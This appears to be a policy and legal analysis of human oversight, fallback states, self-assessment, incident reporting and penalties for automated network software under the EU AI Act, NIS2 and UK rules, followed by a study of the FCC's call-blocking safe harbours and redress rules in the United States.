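Requiring approval gives a person the most control over a single decision, but someone must first choose which decisions need approval. If the software rates the risk of its own changes, a rating error can keep a change that needed review from reaching a person. A fixed rule is safer, such as requiring a person to approve any change to a cell that serves a hospital.

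The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the change goes ahead after ten minutes of silence, the engineer can only object, and on a busy night she may miss the chance. If the change lapses, the network may go without an adjustment it needs. The better default depends on which error is worse, so it should differ between an energy-saving measure and a repair.

Rakuten uses human approval for a separate tool, in which a large language model recommends how much computing capacity to reserve for network software. According to Soldani and colleagues, the average potential saving was 61%. Waiting for approval does little harm, because reserving too much capacity for another day wastes money but does not normally interrupt calls.

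Limits set in advance work even in a loop that acts every few milliseconds. Rakuten's energy-saving software can do only two things: switch off two of the four transmitting paths in a 4G cell, and take a 5G cell out of service and bring it back. It cannot set an antenna angle wrongly because it has no access to the angles.

Limits protect only against dangers that someone has foreseen. Steps that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. Switching off one cell may leave its neighbours with enough capacity, but switching off twelve in the same district does not. Operators therefore need limits for whole areas as well as for single cells, and the area limits must cover the combined effect of all the loops acting there.

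Live monitoring lets people react to dangers that nobody foresaw, if they can see the signs. At Rakuten, a 5G cell that is out of service may supply no performance data, so the software relies partly on data from the underlying 4G network. An engineer watching the same data would also have only an indirect view of what customers are missing. If she decides something is wrong and stops the loop, this affects every cell it controls, including those it was managing well.

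People have the most evidence at the rollback stage, because they can see what the change did. Rakuten's software rolls back its own changes when performance indicators worsen, and opens a ticket for staff if failures recur. This is faster than waiting for an engineer, but it is not human override. Article 14 requires that people can reverse an output, so a high-risk system with automatic rollback would also need a manual control.

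That control must also make the reversal last. Suppose that an engineer wakes a sleeping carrier at 1.10 a.m. Five minutes later, the loop reads nearly the same traffic data and puts the carrier back to sleep. The engineer needs a way to hold the setting until she releases it, and the hold has to apply to every loop that can change the setting.

### Whether limits and a stop are enough for Article 14

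When a high-risk system acts within milliseconds, people can set limits on it, stop it and sometimes reverse its decisions, but they cannot reject a particular decision before it takes effect. A strict reader could argue that such a system breaks Article 14(4)(d), because nobody can override its output "in any particular situation". On that reading, the provider would have to slow the system down or keep it off the market.

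The more lenient reading is better. Article 14 requires the abilities only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, and it expressly accepts reversal as an alternative to override. A system that disconnects a damaged line in 50 milliseconds protects people by acting without waiting for them, so making it wait would increase the risks that human oversight is supposed to reduce. CEN's clause on technically infeasible intervention also supports this reading, though a draft standard cannot settle what the Act means.

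This reading should not excuse a system that is fast only because speed is convenient. If a grid tool could wait two minutes before disconnecting a district, the provider can hardly call human intervention infeasible because the software acts in one second. To rely on proportionality, a provider should be able to show how quickly the danger develops and why delay would make it worse. It should also place tighter limits on the system to compensate, since nobody can correct an individual decision in time.

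### Why stopping can be dangerous

Unlike a lift or a train, whose obvious safe state is standing still, a telephone network or an electricity grid has no obvious safe state, because people depend on its continued operation. A stop button ends the software's decisions, but calls and electricity keep flowing through whatever configuration the software last set.

Suppose an energy-saving loop has put 3,000 radio carriers to sleep by 3 a.m., when an engineer sees strange commands and stops the loop. Nothing happens at first, because few people are using their phones. By 8 a.m. commuters need the extra capacity, but the software that would have reactivated the carriers is off. The network becomes congested as a result, five hours after the stop and perhaps after the engineer's shift has ended.

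This problem is easy to fix because the stop can also switch all the carriers back on, in stages if necessary, which wastes electricity but restores capacity. A safe default for antenna angles is harder to find. The settings from before the software was installed may be two years old and leave a new housing estate without coverage, while the most recent ones may contain the error that led the engineer to press the button.

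The timing of an override also matters when software controls power flows. If an engineer halts the software halfway through moving load from one line to another, both lines may be in a worse state than before. The software may need to finish or reverse the step before it stops.

Article 14 requires a "safe state" without defining it. Article 15(4) mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as measures that a provider may use to make a system robust. In a network, a usable fallback has to meet several conditions:

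- The provider and the operator have chosen it in advance for each type of fault, since freezing the settings may suit a faulty forecast but not a burst of wrong commands.
- It suits the present traffic, weather and equipment, not only those on the day of installation.
- It works without the AI system's forecasts, servers and data.
- Engineers can still send commands to the equipment if the network they are repairing has failed.
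- Staff can run the network in this state until someone has fixed the software.
- The operator has tested it under realistic load, including the return to automatic control.

Repair time also matters because Article 26(5) can require a deployer to suspend use of a system. The duty applies when the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. EU product rules define such a risk as one beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so an ordinary error is not enough. But the article contains no exception for a network that is less safe without the system.

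A grid company might discover in January that its software misses most overloads on icy lines. It may then have to manage without the software for the rest of the winter. If it has removed its older alarms and no longer employs the engineers who knew how to use them, it can obey the law only by running the grid with less protection. The company needs to prepare for this before it buys the software, and keeping the old alarms will reduce the savings that justified the purchase.

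### What telecom standards leave open

Operators cannot rely on telecom standards for these controls. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) surveys the main specifications and finds no standard step in which a person or other software checks an AI decision before the network carries it out.

3GPP's specification for managing AI, TS 28.105, lets an operator test a model in an emulated environment before deployment. Once the model is running, the operator can receive reports on its performance, including the confidence level of its decisions. The operator can also deactivate the function that runs the model. According to Sharma, deactivation is the only intervention available, and it blocks every decision from that function, not only the one that looks unsafe.

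For a high-risk system, such a switch would partly provide the power to interrupt in Article 14(4)(e). It would not satisfy Article 14(4)(d), which requires that a person be able to reject an output in a particular situation. Deactivating the software does not by itself restore settings it has already changed, so the operator has to arrange the safe state separately.

The O-RAN Alliance's security group rates the manipulation of a model's output as a high-impact threat, because an attacker could use it to make the network take wrong decisions. The group recommends monitoring as a protection, but Sharma points out that it does not specify what to monitor, how to judge whether an output is safe, what to do if it isn't, or how to log the decision for an audit. O-RAN has a mechanism for detecting conflicts over parameters, but the standards do not rank AI decisions by how much harm they could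 do. They therefore do not distinguish a small change in transmission power from the shutdown of a cell that carries emergency calls.

Sharma works for Ericsson and proposes a mechanism to fill these gaps, which is a reason to read the survey with some care. According to the paper, AI that manages critical telecom infrastructure is likely to be high-risk, but the Commission's draft guidelines suggest that most of it is not high-risk. If the draft stands, Article 14 will give 3GPP and O-RAN little reason to add the missing controls.

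Products can have controls that the standards lack, as Rakuten's loop does with its fixed limits and rollback, but each supplier can design them differently. An engineer who oversees equipment from three suppliers may have to learn three ways of rejecting a decision and find out which of them also keep the old setting in place. ETSI's rule that a human-reviewed decision takes priority over a conflicting one from the system does not help her if the equipment has no common way to receive her decision. Until the standards provide one, the operator has to specify it in each purchasing contract and test that it works when the products run together.

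## Who inspects the records and what penalties follow

For most high-risk infrastructure systems, the provider, rather than an outside body, checks the logs, instructions and override controls before the system goes into service. Public authorities can ask to see the results later. Security regulators supervise the operator more closely, but the rules they enforce do not require it to record why its software made a decision.

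Suppose a vendor sells software that detects dangerous grid overloads and can disconnect power lines. The sale takes place in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties start, and the buyer is a grid company that its government has identified as a critical entity.

### The provider checks its own system

Under Article 43(2) of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the vendor follows a procedure called internal control. Annex VI sets out what it must do:

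1. Verify that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. Examine the technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the Act's requirements, including those on logging, transparency and human oversight.
3. Verify that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation.

The documentation must exist before the software is sold. Annex IV requires it to include a description of the software and its development, an assessment of the oversight measures the software needs, and signed and dated test reports.

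The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. It takes legal responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration. It must keep the declaration for ten years, but has to give the authorities a copy only if they ask.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the software keeps learning after the sale, changes that the vendor determined in advance and described in the documentation do not count as substantial. A vendor that plans for a wide range of changes could therefore go years without reassessing its product.

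The procedure covers only what the vendor sells. The grid company, as the deployer, is responsible for having enough trained engineers on shift, and the Act doesn't require anyone to verify this before the software goes live.

Internal control has two exceptions. First, if product law also covers the system, as it may for AI inside radio equipment, the provider follows that law's procedure, which can involve an outside body. Second, under Article 46, an authority can allow a system into service temporarily for exceptional reasons, such as protecting key infrastructure, while the provider completes the assessment. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements, which will be hard to establish in an emergency.

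### One harmonised standard so far

A vendor can assess itself more confidently if it has a harmonised standard to follow. As of late October 2026 the only one was EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first standard supporting the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's briefing of 21 October lists the other standards as still under development.

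EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and controls its work. It will help the vendor with the first step of internal control, but it does not create a presumption that the vendor's logs, instructions or stop button comply.

Even the standard's effect on quality management is slightly uncertain, because Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, while the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. The July 2026 amendment mentions both sections in the paragraph on requesting standards but leaves Article 40(1) unchanged. Authorities will probably accept the standard anyway, since the Commission has approved it for this purpose.

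The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union disagree about whether the second deadline for the other standards was August 2025 or August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the Commission updated its request only in June 2025, but the standards bodies also missed that deadline for most of the standards.

If the delay continues, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption. Providers that depart from them must show that their solution is at least equivalent. If standards are lacking, providers of biometric systems must use a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved. Infrastructure providers assess their own systems whether or not standards exist.

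### Turning a legal duty into a check

Without standards, someone still has to decide what to check, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) offers a list. The paper, by researchers at institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, groups the Act's duties under eleven headings, divides each into smaller requirements, and matches these to checks from technical standards, an audit manual and academic research.

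The checks are either "controls", which establish whether a process, document or safeguard exists, or "tests", which measure how a system behaves. The table shows three of the controls, each with an example of how an auditor might apply it to the overload software.

| Subject | Check | Possible application |
|---|---|---|
| Manual override | Confirm that a person can take control at any time | Ask the engineer on duty to reject a simulated disconnection, and time her |
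| Audit trail | Ensure that tamper-evident logs record actions and decisions | Change one entry in a copy of the log and see whether the system detects it |
| Human fallback | Check that control can pass to a person if the system fails | Cut off the forecasts in a test environment and see who takes over, and with what information |

The applications require more than the oversight checks cover. All seven oversight checks that Buscemi and colleagues list are controls rather than tests, so an auditor could approve the override after seeing a button and a written procedure, even if the engineer needs four minutes to find the right screen. For robustness, the same list includes tests such as deliberately introducing faults under production-like conditions, and human oversight needs similar tests.

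The list also departs from the Act in places. Its override check makes no exception for systems that act too fast for a person to intervene, and it requires tamper-evident logs, which Article 12 does not. Buscemi and colleagues present their mapping as a reusable reference, not a definitive reading of the law. They illustrate it with a system from the car industry, so an auditor of grid software would have to adapt it.

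### A register the public may not see

Providers of most other Annex III systems, including credit-scoring systems, must register them in an EU database before sale, and the public can read most of that database. For infrastructure systems, Article 49(5) requires only registration "at national level". It does not specify who registers the system, when, with what information, or who may read the entry, so national law has to settle these points.

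There is a good reason for secrecy, since a list of the software that protects each grid would help an attacker. But a provider that concludes its Annex III system is exempt under Article 6(3) must register it in the EU database, with no exception for infrastructure. Oddly, a tool that only converts inspection reports into a common format could therefore appear in a public database, while the software that disconnects power lines appears in a national register that may be closed.

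The Commission wanted to abolish registration for exempt systems, but the legislators kept it, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*. Many telecom systems fall outside Annex III altogether and will not appear in either register.

### What the AI authority can demand

Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority for the Act. The authority can demand full access to the vendor's documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. Under Article 21, it can also make a reasoned request for the automatic logs that the vendor controls. If the grid company holds the logs, the authority can ask the company for them, and the company must cooperate under Article 26(12).

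The authority can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted other ways of testing or found them insufficient.

These powers reach only records that the software made and someone kept.

The Commission's AI Office is the only supervisor for many AI products that providers build on their own general-purpose models, such as large language models, but the July amendment leaves infrastructure systems to national authorities. If a national authority cannot get information about the underlying model despite appropriate efforts, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

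The authorities may still not be ready, and their slow preparation helped to delay the high-risk duties. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that some countries lacked supervisory structures. Article 70 requires the authorities to have staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, and health and safety risks, among other things. It does not mention power grids or telephone networks, so an inspector may need outside help to judge whether a disconnection made sense.

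### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, the vendor must report a serious incident once it has established that the AI system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest permissible date depends on the harm and counts from when the vendor or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement;
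- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment.

The first report may be incomplete. The vendor must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification and inform the Commission immediately. If the grid company discovers the incident, Article 26(5) requires it to tell the vendor first and then the authority.

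The word "irreversible" could exclude most outages. Suppose the software wrongly disconnects a district for nine hours in January and nobody is hurt. The disruption is serious, but on a natural reading it is not irreversible, because the power comes back. The vendor may not have to report it under the AI Act unless the cold burst enough pipes to count as serious harm to property.

NIS2 has no such condition. When a significant incident occurs, which includes severe disruption of its service, the grid company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that. The security authority would hear about the nine-hour outage the next day, but the AI authority might never hear about it.

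Article 73(9) could widen this gap. If a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights obligations. The Act does not name the equivalent laws. If NIS2 counts, a grid company that develops its own overload software could report a fatal error to the security authority alone, while an outside vendor selling the same software would have to inform the AI authority.

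### Fines under the AI Act

A provider or deployer that breaches its main duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers is €7.5 million or 1%. The limit for small and medium-sized companies, and since July 2026 also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", is the lower of the two amounts.

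A grid company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. A vendor with a turnover of €4 million would face at most €120,000, even though it decides what the software logs and how engineers can stop it. The vendor may worry more about losing a customer than about the fine.

Article 99(4) lists the duties that carry the €15 million maximum fine, but the list does not include incident reporting under Article 73 or national registration. Member states must set their own penalties for breaches of those two duties, so a vendor that hides an incident could face very different consequences in neighbouring countries. But the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision.

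Each member state also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, which matters for publicly owned water and energy companies. When setting a fine, an authority must consider how many people the breach affected, whether the company reported it, and whether another regulator has already fined the company for the same conduct.

An authority can also order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market. A grid company that relies on the system would then need a working fallback, as it would after a suspension.

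### Security supervision in the EU and the UK

NIS2 treats every critical entity as an "essential" entity, the class that authorities supervise most closely. If the Commission's draft guidelines stand, every company that uses a high-risk infrastructure system under Annex III will belong to this class. Medium-sized and larger telecom operators will too, even if none of their AI is high-risk.

Authorities can visit and inspect an essential entity without an incident or a specific suspicion. They can also require regular audits by an independent body, scan systems for weaknesses, and demand evidence that the company follows its own security policies. They can then issue warnings and binding instructions, or appoint an officer to monitor compliance. National law must set the maximum fine no lower than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

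Unlike the AI Act, NIS2 also holds managers personally accountable. They must approve and oversee the company's security measures, and member states must make it possible to hold them liable for breaches. If an essential entity ignores an authority's orders, the authority can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from exercising managerial functions.

In the UK, Ofcom supervises telecom security under the Communications Act 2003, which Parliament strengthened in 2021. Ofcom can require a provider to test its network, make staff available for interview, and let inspectors see equipment and documents. It can also ask why a provider departed from the government's code of practice. For breaches of security duties, it can fine a company up to 10% of its relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day if the breach continues. It can fine a company up to £10 million for refusing to give information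 or an explanation. People who suffer loss because of a breach can sue the provider, but only with Ofcom's consent.

The UK rules and NIS2 both cover losses of service that no attacker caused. The UK definition of a security compromise includes anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality. If an AI tool shuts down 200 mobile cells by mistake, the regulator can investigate, and the operator's final report under NIS2 must give the likely root cause.

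The table shows what evidence each authority can expect about a particular automated decision. The percentages refer to turnover, and the higher amount applies except where the AI Act makes an exception for smaller companies.

| Authority | When it can act | Highest fine | Evidence about the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority, AI Act | After a report or complaint, or on its own initiative | €15 million or 3% | Logs, if the system is high-risk and someone kept them |
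| NIS2 authority | At any time, for essential entities | At least €10 million or 2% | The root cause, as the operator describes it |
| Ofcom | At any time | 10% of relevant turnover | The account that obtained access, and whatever else the operator recorded |
| Data protection authority, GDPR | After a complaint, or on its own initiative | €20 million or 4% | The logic and the personal data, if the decision was about an individual |

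For the 200 cells, the NIS2 authority or Ofcom could count on seeing evidence about security, such as whether an intruder had used the tool's account. Either would see evidence about the decision itself, such as the traffic forecast and the model version, only if the operator had chosen to keep it. The AI authority would have no logs to request under the Act, because the tool is probably not high-risk. The data protection authority would have no case, because the decision was not about an individual.

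### Is self-assessment enough?

Cost is the simplest argument for letting infrastructure providers assess themselves. An outside assessment brings fees and delay, which would burden small vendors most. Notified bodies may also lack people who understand both machine learning and power grids, in which case the vendor would pay for a superficial review. A vendor that assesses itself is still responsible, since it signs the declaration and can be fined if the declaration is wrong.

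The other argument against using an outside assessor is secrecy, but this justifies strict conditions for the assessor more than it justifies having none. Documentation for the overload software could reveal which failures it misses and how to trigger a disconnection, and every additional organisation that stores it gives attackers another target. However, the Act binds notified bodies and their staff to professional secrecy, and grid companies already open their systems to independent security auditors under NIS2.

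One argument against self-assessment is that the vendor has a financial interest in passing, and the Act's vague wording makes passing easy. The vendor decides what level of logging is appropriate, builds it, and then confirms that it was appropriate. The harmonised standards that could limit its discretion are mostly missing. A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system would also expire after at most four years, whereas the vendor's own declaration has no expiry date. The vendor must keep the declaration up to date, but no date is set for anyone to review the software again.

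Independent assessment would be worth its cost for software that can cut off supply by itself, at least for parts such as override and fallback, which are easy to get wrong and can be tested. The Commission could introduce this without new legislation, because Article 43(6) allows it to apply the notified-body procedure, "or parts thereof", to infrastructure systems. It would first have to consider how well internal control prevents risks and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

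The Commission will need evidence to make that judgement, but none exists yet because the duties have not started. Evidence may remain scarce after December 2027 if providers treat most outages as reversible and do not report them under the Act.

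## Automated call blocking in the United States

Telephone companies in the United States already follow detailed rules on automated call blocking, while the EU's duties for high-risk AI have not started yet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, requires the companies to notify callers whose calls they block and to handle complaints. For one kind of blocking, it gives them legal protection only if humans oversee the process. The rules cover any software that analyses calls, whether or not it uses AI.

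American carriers generally have to complete the calls they receive, so they need a legal basis for blocking any. The public has good reason to want some calls blocked. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025), the latest in a series of similarly titled orders, estimates that illegal and unwanted calls cost consumers $13.5 billion a year.

### How software judges a call

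In 2019 the FCC allowed carriers to switch on call blocking by default, as long as customers could opt out. The ruling, the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2019), gives examples of signals that blocking software could reasonably combine:

- a large burst of calls in a short time;
- a short average call, or a low share of calls that connect;
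- numbers dialled in sequence;
- "neighbour spoofing", in which the caller fakes a number similar to the recipient's own;
- many calls from an invalid number;
- many complaints about the line.

The FCC did not prescribe weights or a threshold, partly because rigid rules could help callers evade blocking. Most of the signals describe calling patterns rather than the content of calls. A school closing for snow may call 3,000 parents in ten minutes and leave each a 15-second message, a pattern much like that of a scam campaign.

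To qualify for legal protection, call-blocking software must also take caller ID authentication into account where it is available. Under the American authentication system, STIR/SHAKEN, the carrier that puts a call onto an internet-based network attaches an encrypted statement that grades the call A, B or C. Grade A means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. Grade B means it knows the customer but has not verified that link. Grade C means the call came from elsewhere, for example through an international gateway.

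The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) cites a study that found authentication on 86% of the traffic between large carriers. Many other calls arrive without it because STIR/SHAKEN does not work on older networks. A low authentication grade does not prove that a number is fake, and the FCC does not protect carriers that block calls based on authentication alone.

Carriers must also block calls from numbers on a "do-not-originate" list, such as the number of a bank helpline that never makes outgoing calls. The carrier simply checks the number against the list, and the FCC does not require it to notify the caller.

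### Two safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2020) created one for blocking that customers can opt out of. A later FCC document with the same title (2021), which took effect that May, extended the protection to network-based blocking, which applies to every customer. Both safe harbours protect the terminating provider, the carrier that serves the person receiving the call.

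The conditions are in section 64.1200(k) of Title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The table follows the July 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online edition.

| Condition | Opt-out blocking, (k)(3) | Network-based blocking, (k)(11) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls covered | Unwanted calls | Calls in a pattern that is highly likely to be illegal |
| Reasonable analytics that consider caller ID authentication | Yes | Yes |
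| Customers can opt out | Yes | No |
| Information for customers | Enough for an informed choice | A statement that the carrier blocks such calls |
| Analytics are non-discriminatory and competitively neutral | Yes | Yes |
| No separate charge to customers | Yes | Yes |
| Complaint process for callers | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight and network monitoring | No | Yes |
| When blocking must stop | Promptly, once the carrier accepts a complaint | As soon as the carrier knows the calls are likely lawful |

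Unwanted calls are a much wider category than illegal calls and can include lawful sales calls, so customers must be able to refuse opt-out blocking. To help them make an informed choice, the FCC expects carriers to explain in plain language how the software decides which calls to block, that it may block calls customers want, and how to turn it off. The rule does not require carriers to let customers exempt a particular caller, such as a child's school, while keeping the blocking on for everyone else.

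Carriers receive calls from their rivals' customers. The competitive neutrality requirement bars a carrier from treating those calls as riskier just because a competitor sent them.

Neither safe harbour requires a carrier to use analytics or employ reviewers. A carrier that ignores a condition loses the protection and may then be liable for failing to complete calls. The protection covers only liability under the Communications Act and the FCC's rules, so it does not expressly cover contract claims, for example.

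### From a wrongly blocked call to a correction

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday a clinic sends 4,000 patients a recorded message saying that Thursday's vaccinations have moved to another building. One carrier's software detects a burst of short calls and blocks them under the carrier's opt-out programme.

The carrier must immediately return a response code to the clinic's phone system. Since 25 March 2026, the FCC has required this code to be 603+ for calls on internet-based networks. The code is part of the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), the signalling standard for such calls. It replaces the word "Decline" in an ordinary 603 code with "Network Blocked", and adds contact details for a complaint and a statement that analytics caused the block.

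The main improvement in code 603+ is the contact details. Carriers could previously use code 608, which in practice showed callers that analytics had blocked a call but not which company was responsible. TCN, which supplies call-centre software, told the FCC that it took 10 to 20 hours to diagnose one wrongful block and open a ticket with the right carrier. The FCC expects 603+ to remove most of that work, but it made this prediction in its order, before carriers had to use the code.

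The notice may still fail to reach the clinic in a useful form. If the clinic's software reads only the number 603, it may record that patients declined the call. The FCC accepts that callers may have to modify their equipment, and expects high-volume callers to do so. Part of the route may also run over an older network, which uses a different code that carries less information. When a carrier translates that code back, the clinic may receive an ordinary 603.

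Even a complete notice need only give analytics as the reason for the block, although the FCC says that callers will learn "when and why" software blocked their calls. The clinic does not learn that its burst of calls triggered the block, or that spreading them over the morning might have prevented it. Once a carrier has checked the clinic's identity, it could explain which signal triggered the block, but telling every caller would also help scammers.

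The clinic can now complain through the single point of contact that the carrier must publish on its website. The carrier may not charge for a complaint made in good faith. It must send a status update within 24 hours and resolve the dispute within a "reasonable time", which the rule does not define. Read literally, paragraph (k)(8) applies these time limits only to disputes about caller ID authentication, but the FCC says the 24-hour update is required in blocking disputes generally.

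If the carrier agrees that it should not have blocked the calls, it must promptly stop blocking that number "unless circumstances change". The clinic then has to repeat its calls and may have to complain separately to every other carrier that blocked them.

If customers have agreed to let the carrier block a category that includes legal calls, such as telemarketing, the FCC does not require the carrier to unblock those calls just because the caller shows they are legal. The carrier does have to consider whether the calls fit the category. A caller that thinks the whole blocking programme is unreasonable can petition the FCC for a ruling, but this would probably come too late for a clinic that needs to reach patients within days.

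The patients receive no notice. A patient who suspects a problem can ask her carrier for a free list of the calls to her number that it blocked in the previous 28 days, and the carrier must provide it within three business days. In effect, carriers must keep a 28-day log. The list must give the date, time and calling number of each blocked call, but not the reason. The right covers only opt-out and opt-in programmes, so the list need not include calls from the clinic that were stopped by network-based blocking.

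### The industry's deadlines and callers' complaints

The industry has set itself firmer deadlines than the FCC has imposed. Under USTelecom's *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* (2026), which the trade association's working group adopted on 15 April, participating carriers and the analytics companies that work for them commit to concluding at least 95% of qualifying requests within two business days, or one for critical requests.

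Public health alerts, extreme weather warnings, banks' fraud alerts and urgent notices from medical providers all count as critical. If the clinic complains on Monday morning and the carrier accepts that the message is urgent, the clinic should have an answer on Tuesday. If the carrier treats the request as standard, the answer should come by Wednesday, the day before the vaccinations.

The 95% target measures speed, not accuracy. A refusal counts as a conclusion, so a carrier could meet the target by rejecting every request within an hour. The target also excludes requests that do not qualify, such as a repeat complaint when nothing has changed. Answers may take longer if the analytics company asks for more information, or if a complaint involves several networks or many numbers. The document does not require companies to publish their results, so callers cannot use it to compare companies.

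In the same document, USTelecom says that companies should not charge callers for redress, require them to open an account, or use their complaints to sell them other services. However, companies may limit how long a correction lasts, and their software may block the number again if it finds new evidence of nuisance or fraud. This is sensible because numbers change hands, but the clinic could face the same problem at its next vaccination day.

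The American Bankers Association and other groups representing callers wanted carriers to introduce 603+ within six months instead of twelve, but the FCC feared that many carriers could not do it in time. The National Opinion Research Center, which conducts surveys by phone, wanted a separate code for calls that a customer had chosen to block without analytics. The FCC refused because the code might reveal private choices. Without the code, a survey organisation cannot easily distinguish people who blocked its calls from people who were out.

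Labels are harder for a caller to detect than blocks. A carrier may deliver a clinic's call but display "Scam likely" on the patient's phone. The clinic gets no 603+ notice because the carrier has not blocked the call, and it may notice only that fewer people answer. The FCC acknowledges that such labels may be unrelated to the authentication result and could mislead customers, so a call from a verified number could still carry a spam warning.

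USTelecom's deadlines also apply to labels, but USTelecom describes them as "best practices and not guarantees" and tells callers to examine their own calling habits first. FCC rules give a caller some help if a carrier uses authentication information to decide how to deliver calls, but they do not create a general process for disputing labels.

### What "human oversight" means for a blocked call

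Under the human oversight condition in paragraph (k)(11), the carrier must manage network-based blocking with enough human oversight and monitoring to ensure that it blocks only calls that are highly likely to be illegal. The oversight and monitoring must include a process that reasonably determines, before any blocking starts, that a particular call pattern is highly likely to be illegal.

The definitions in section 64.1200(f) do not include "human oversight", and the rule does not specify how many people a carrier needs, what training they must have or how often they should check the software.

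The FCC's final rule made the human oversight condition more specific than its July 2020 proposal. The proposal would have protected blocking designed to stop calls that are highly likely to be illegal, with enough human oversight to ensure that "blocking is working as intended". The final rule ties the oversight itself to whether the calls are likely to be illegal, and requires the carrier to assess a call pattern before it starts blocking.

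In a later summary, the FCC (2021) describes opt-out blocking, too, as protected only if the carrier manages it with human oversight. Paragraph (k)(3) contains no such condition, and the codified text, not the summary, binds carriers. The summary probably merges the two safe harbours. A cautious carrier might supervise both kinds of blocking anyway, but a caller could not rely on the summary to claim that oversight is required.

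In practice, the condition leads people to review patterns of calls rather than single calls. Suppose an analyst sees 200,000 calls in an hour from newly activated numbers, and people complain that a recording is impersonating the tax office. She approves a blocking rule, and the software then stops the next 50,000 calls that match it. She can feasibly make that one decision, but she could not review each call in the second before it rings. The wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act is stricter, because it requires that people be able to override a high-risk system "in any particular situation".

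The FCC rule does not plainly say that a person must approve every pattern, and a carrier facing a fast-moving scam will want to avoid the delay. Because the rule refers to a "process", the carrier could argue that software may identify the pattern and start blocking while people check the results each week. That argument is weak, because the process is part of the human oversight and monitoring that the rule requires, and it has to come before the blocking.

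The rule does not require carriers to record who approved a pattern or why, but the safe harbour gives them an indirect incentive to do so, because a carrier would need that record to prove it had met the condition. The incentive is weaker once blocking has begun. The carrier must stop when it has "actual knowledge" that the calls are likely lawful, and a carrier that rarely checks its results will rarely have that knowledge. The duty to monitor the network limits this problem only if someone enforces it.

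Neither the FCC rule nor USTelecom's document requires a person to decide a complaint. USTelecom lists factors the company should consider, including the purpose of the calls and negative feedback from users, but software could weigh these too. A caller's right to redress therefore differs from the right to human review under the GDPR.

### Emergency calls

Carriers may not use any of these blocking powers to stop a call to 911, the American emergency number. In 2020 the FCC described a narrow exception for a carrier that "knows without a doubt" that a call is unlawful, but paragraph (k)(5) does not contain it. The FCC considers 911 centres best placed to handle the unwanted calls they receive. The ban does not address calls that fail because of an outage.

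Calls from 911 centres have weaker protection than calls to 911. Carriers must make "all reasonable efforts" not to block calls from 911 centres and government emergency numbers. After a storm, a 911 centre might call back hundreds of people whose calls had dropped, and analytics could misclassify these calls as a robocall campaign. A carrier can reduce this risk by exempting the centre's numbers from blocking, but scammers may fake those numbers.

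In 2020, the FCC declined to create a national list of critical callers because it thought a list would probably do more harm than good. Private hospitals and clinics therefore have no special protection under paragraph (k)(6) against blocking. They must rely on the ordinary complaint process and on USTelecom's one-day target, both of which help only after a call has failed.

### Enforcement and changes in 2026

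Recent FCC enforcement has pressed carriers to let fewer illegal calls through. Mondaq's *Robocall Enforcement Continues Shift Upstream* describes a move from pursuing callers to pursuing the companies that carry, authenticate or otherwise enable their calls. In April 2026 the FCC proposed a minimum fine of $2,500 per call for carriers that fail to vet customers who place calls through them.

In November the FCC acted against eight carriers that had not answered requests to trace illegal calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*. Other carriers had two days from 13 November to stop accepting traffic from the eight. The regulator, not software, decides on such a ban, but the ban also stops any lawful calls from those companies' customers.

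These measures apply to the carrier at the start of a call, which vets its own customers, while the blocking rules apply to the carrier at the end. Large companies do both, and they could face heavy fines for allowing bad calls onto the network, while a safe harbour protects them when their software blocks good ones. They therefore have more reason to make the software strict than accurate, unless wrongly blocked callers complain in large numbers.

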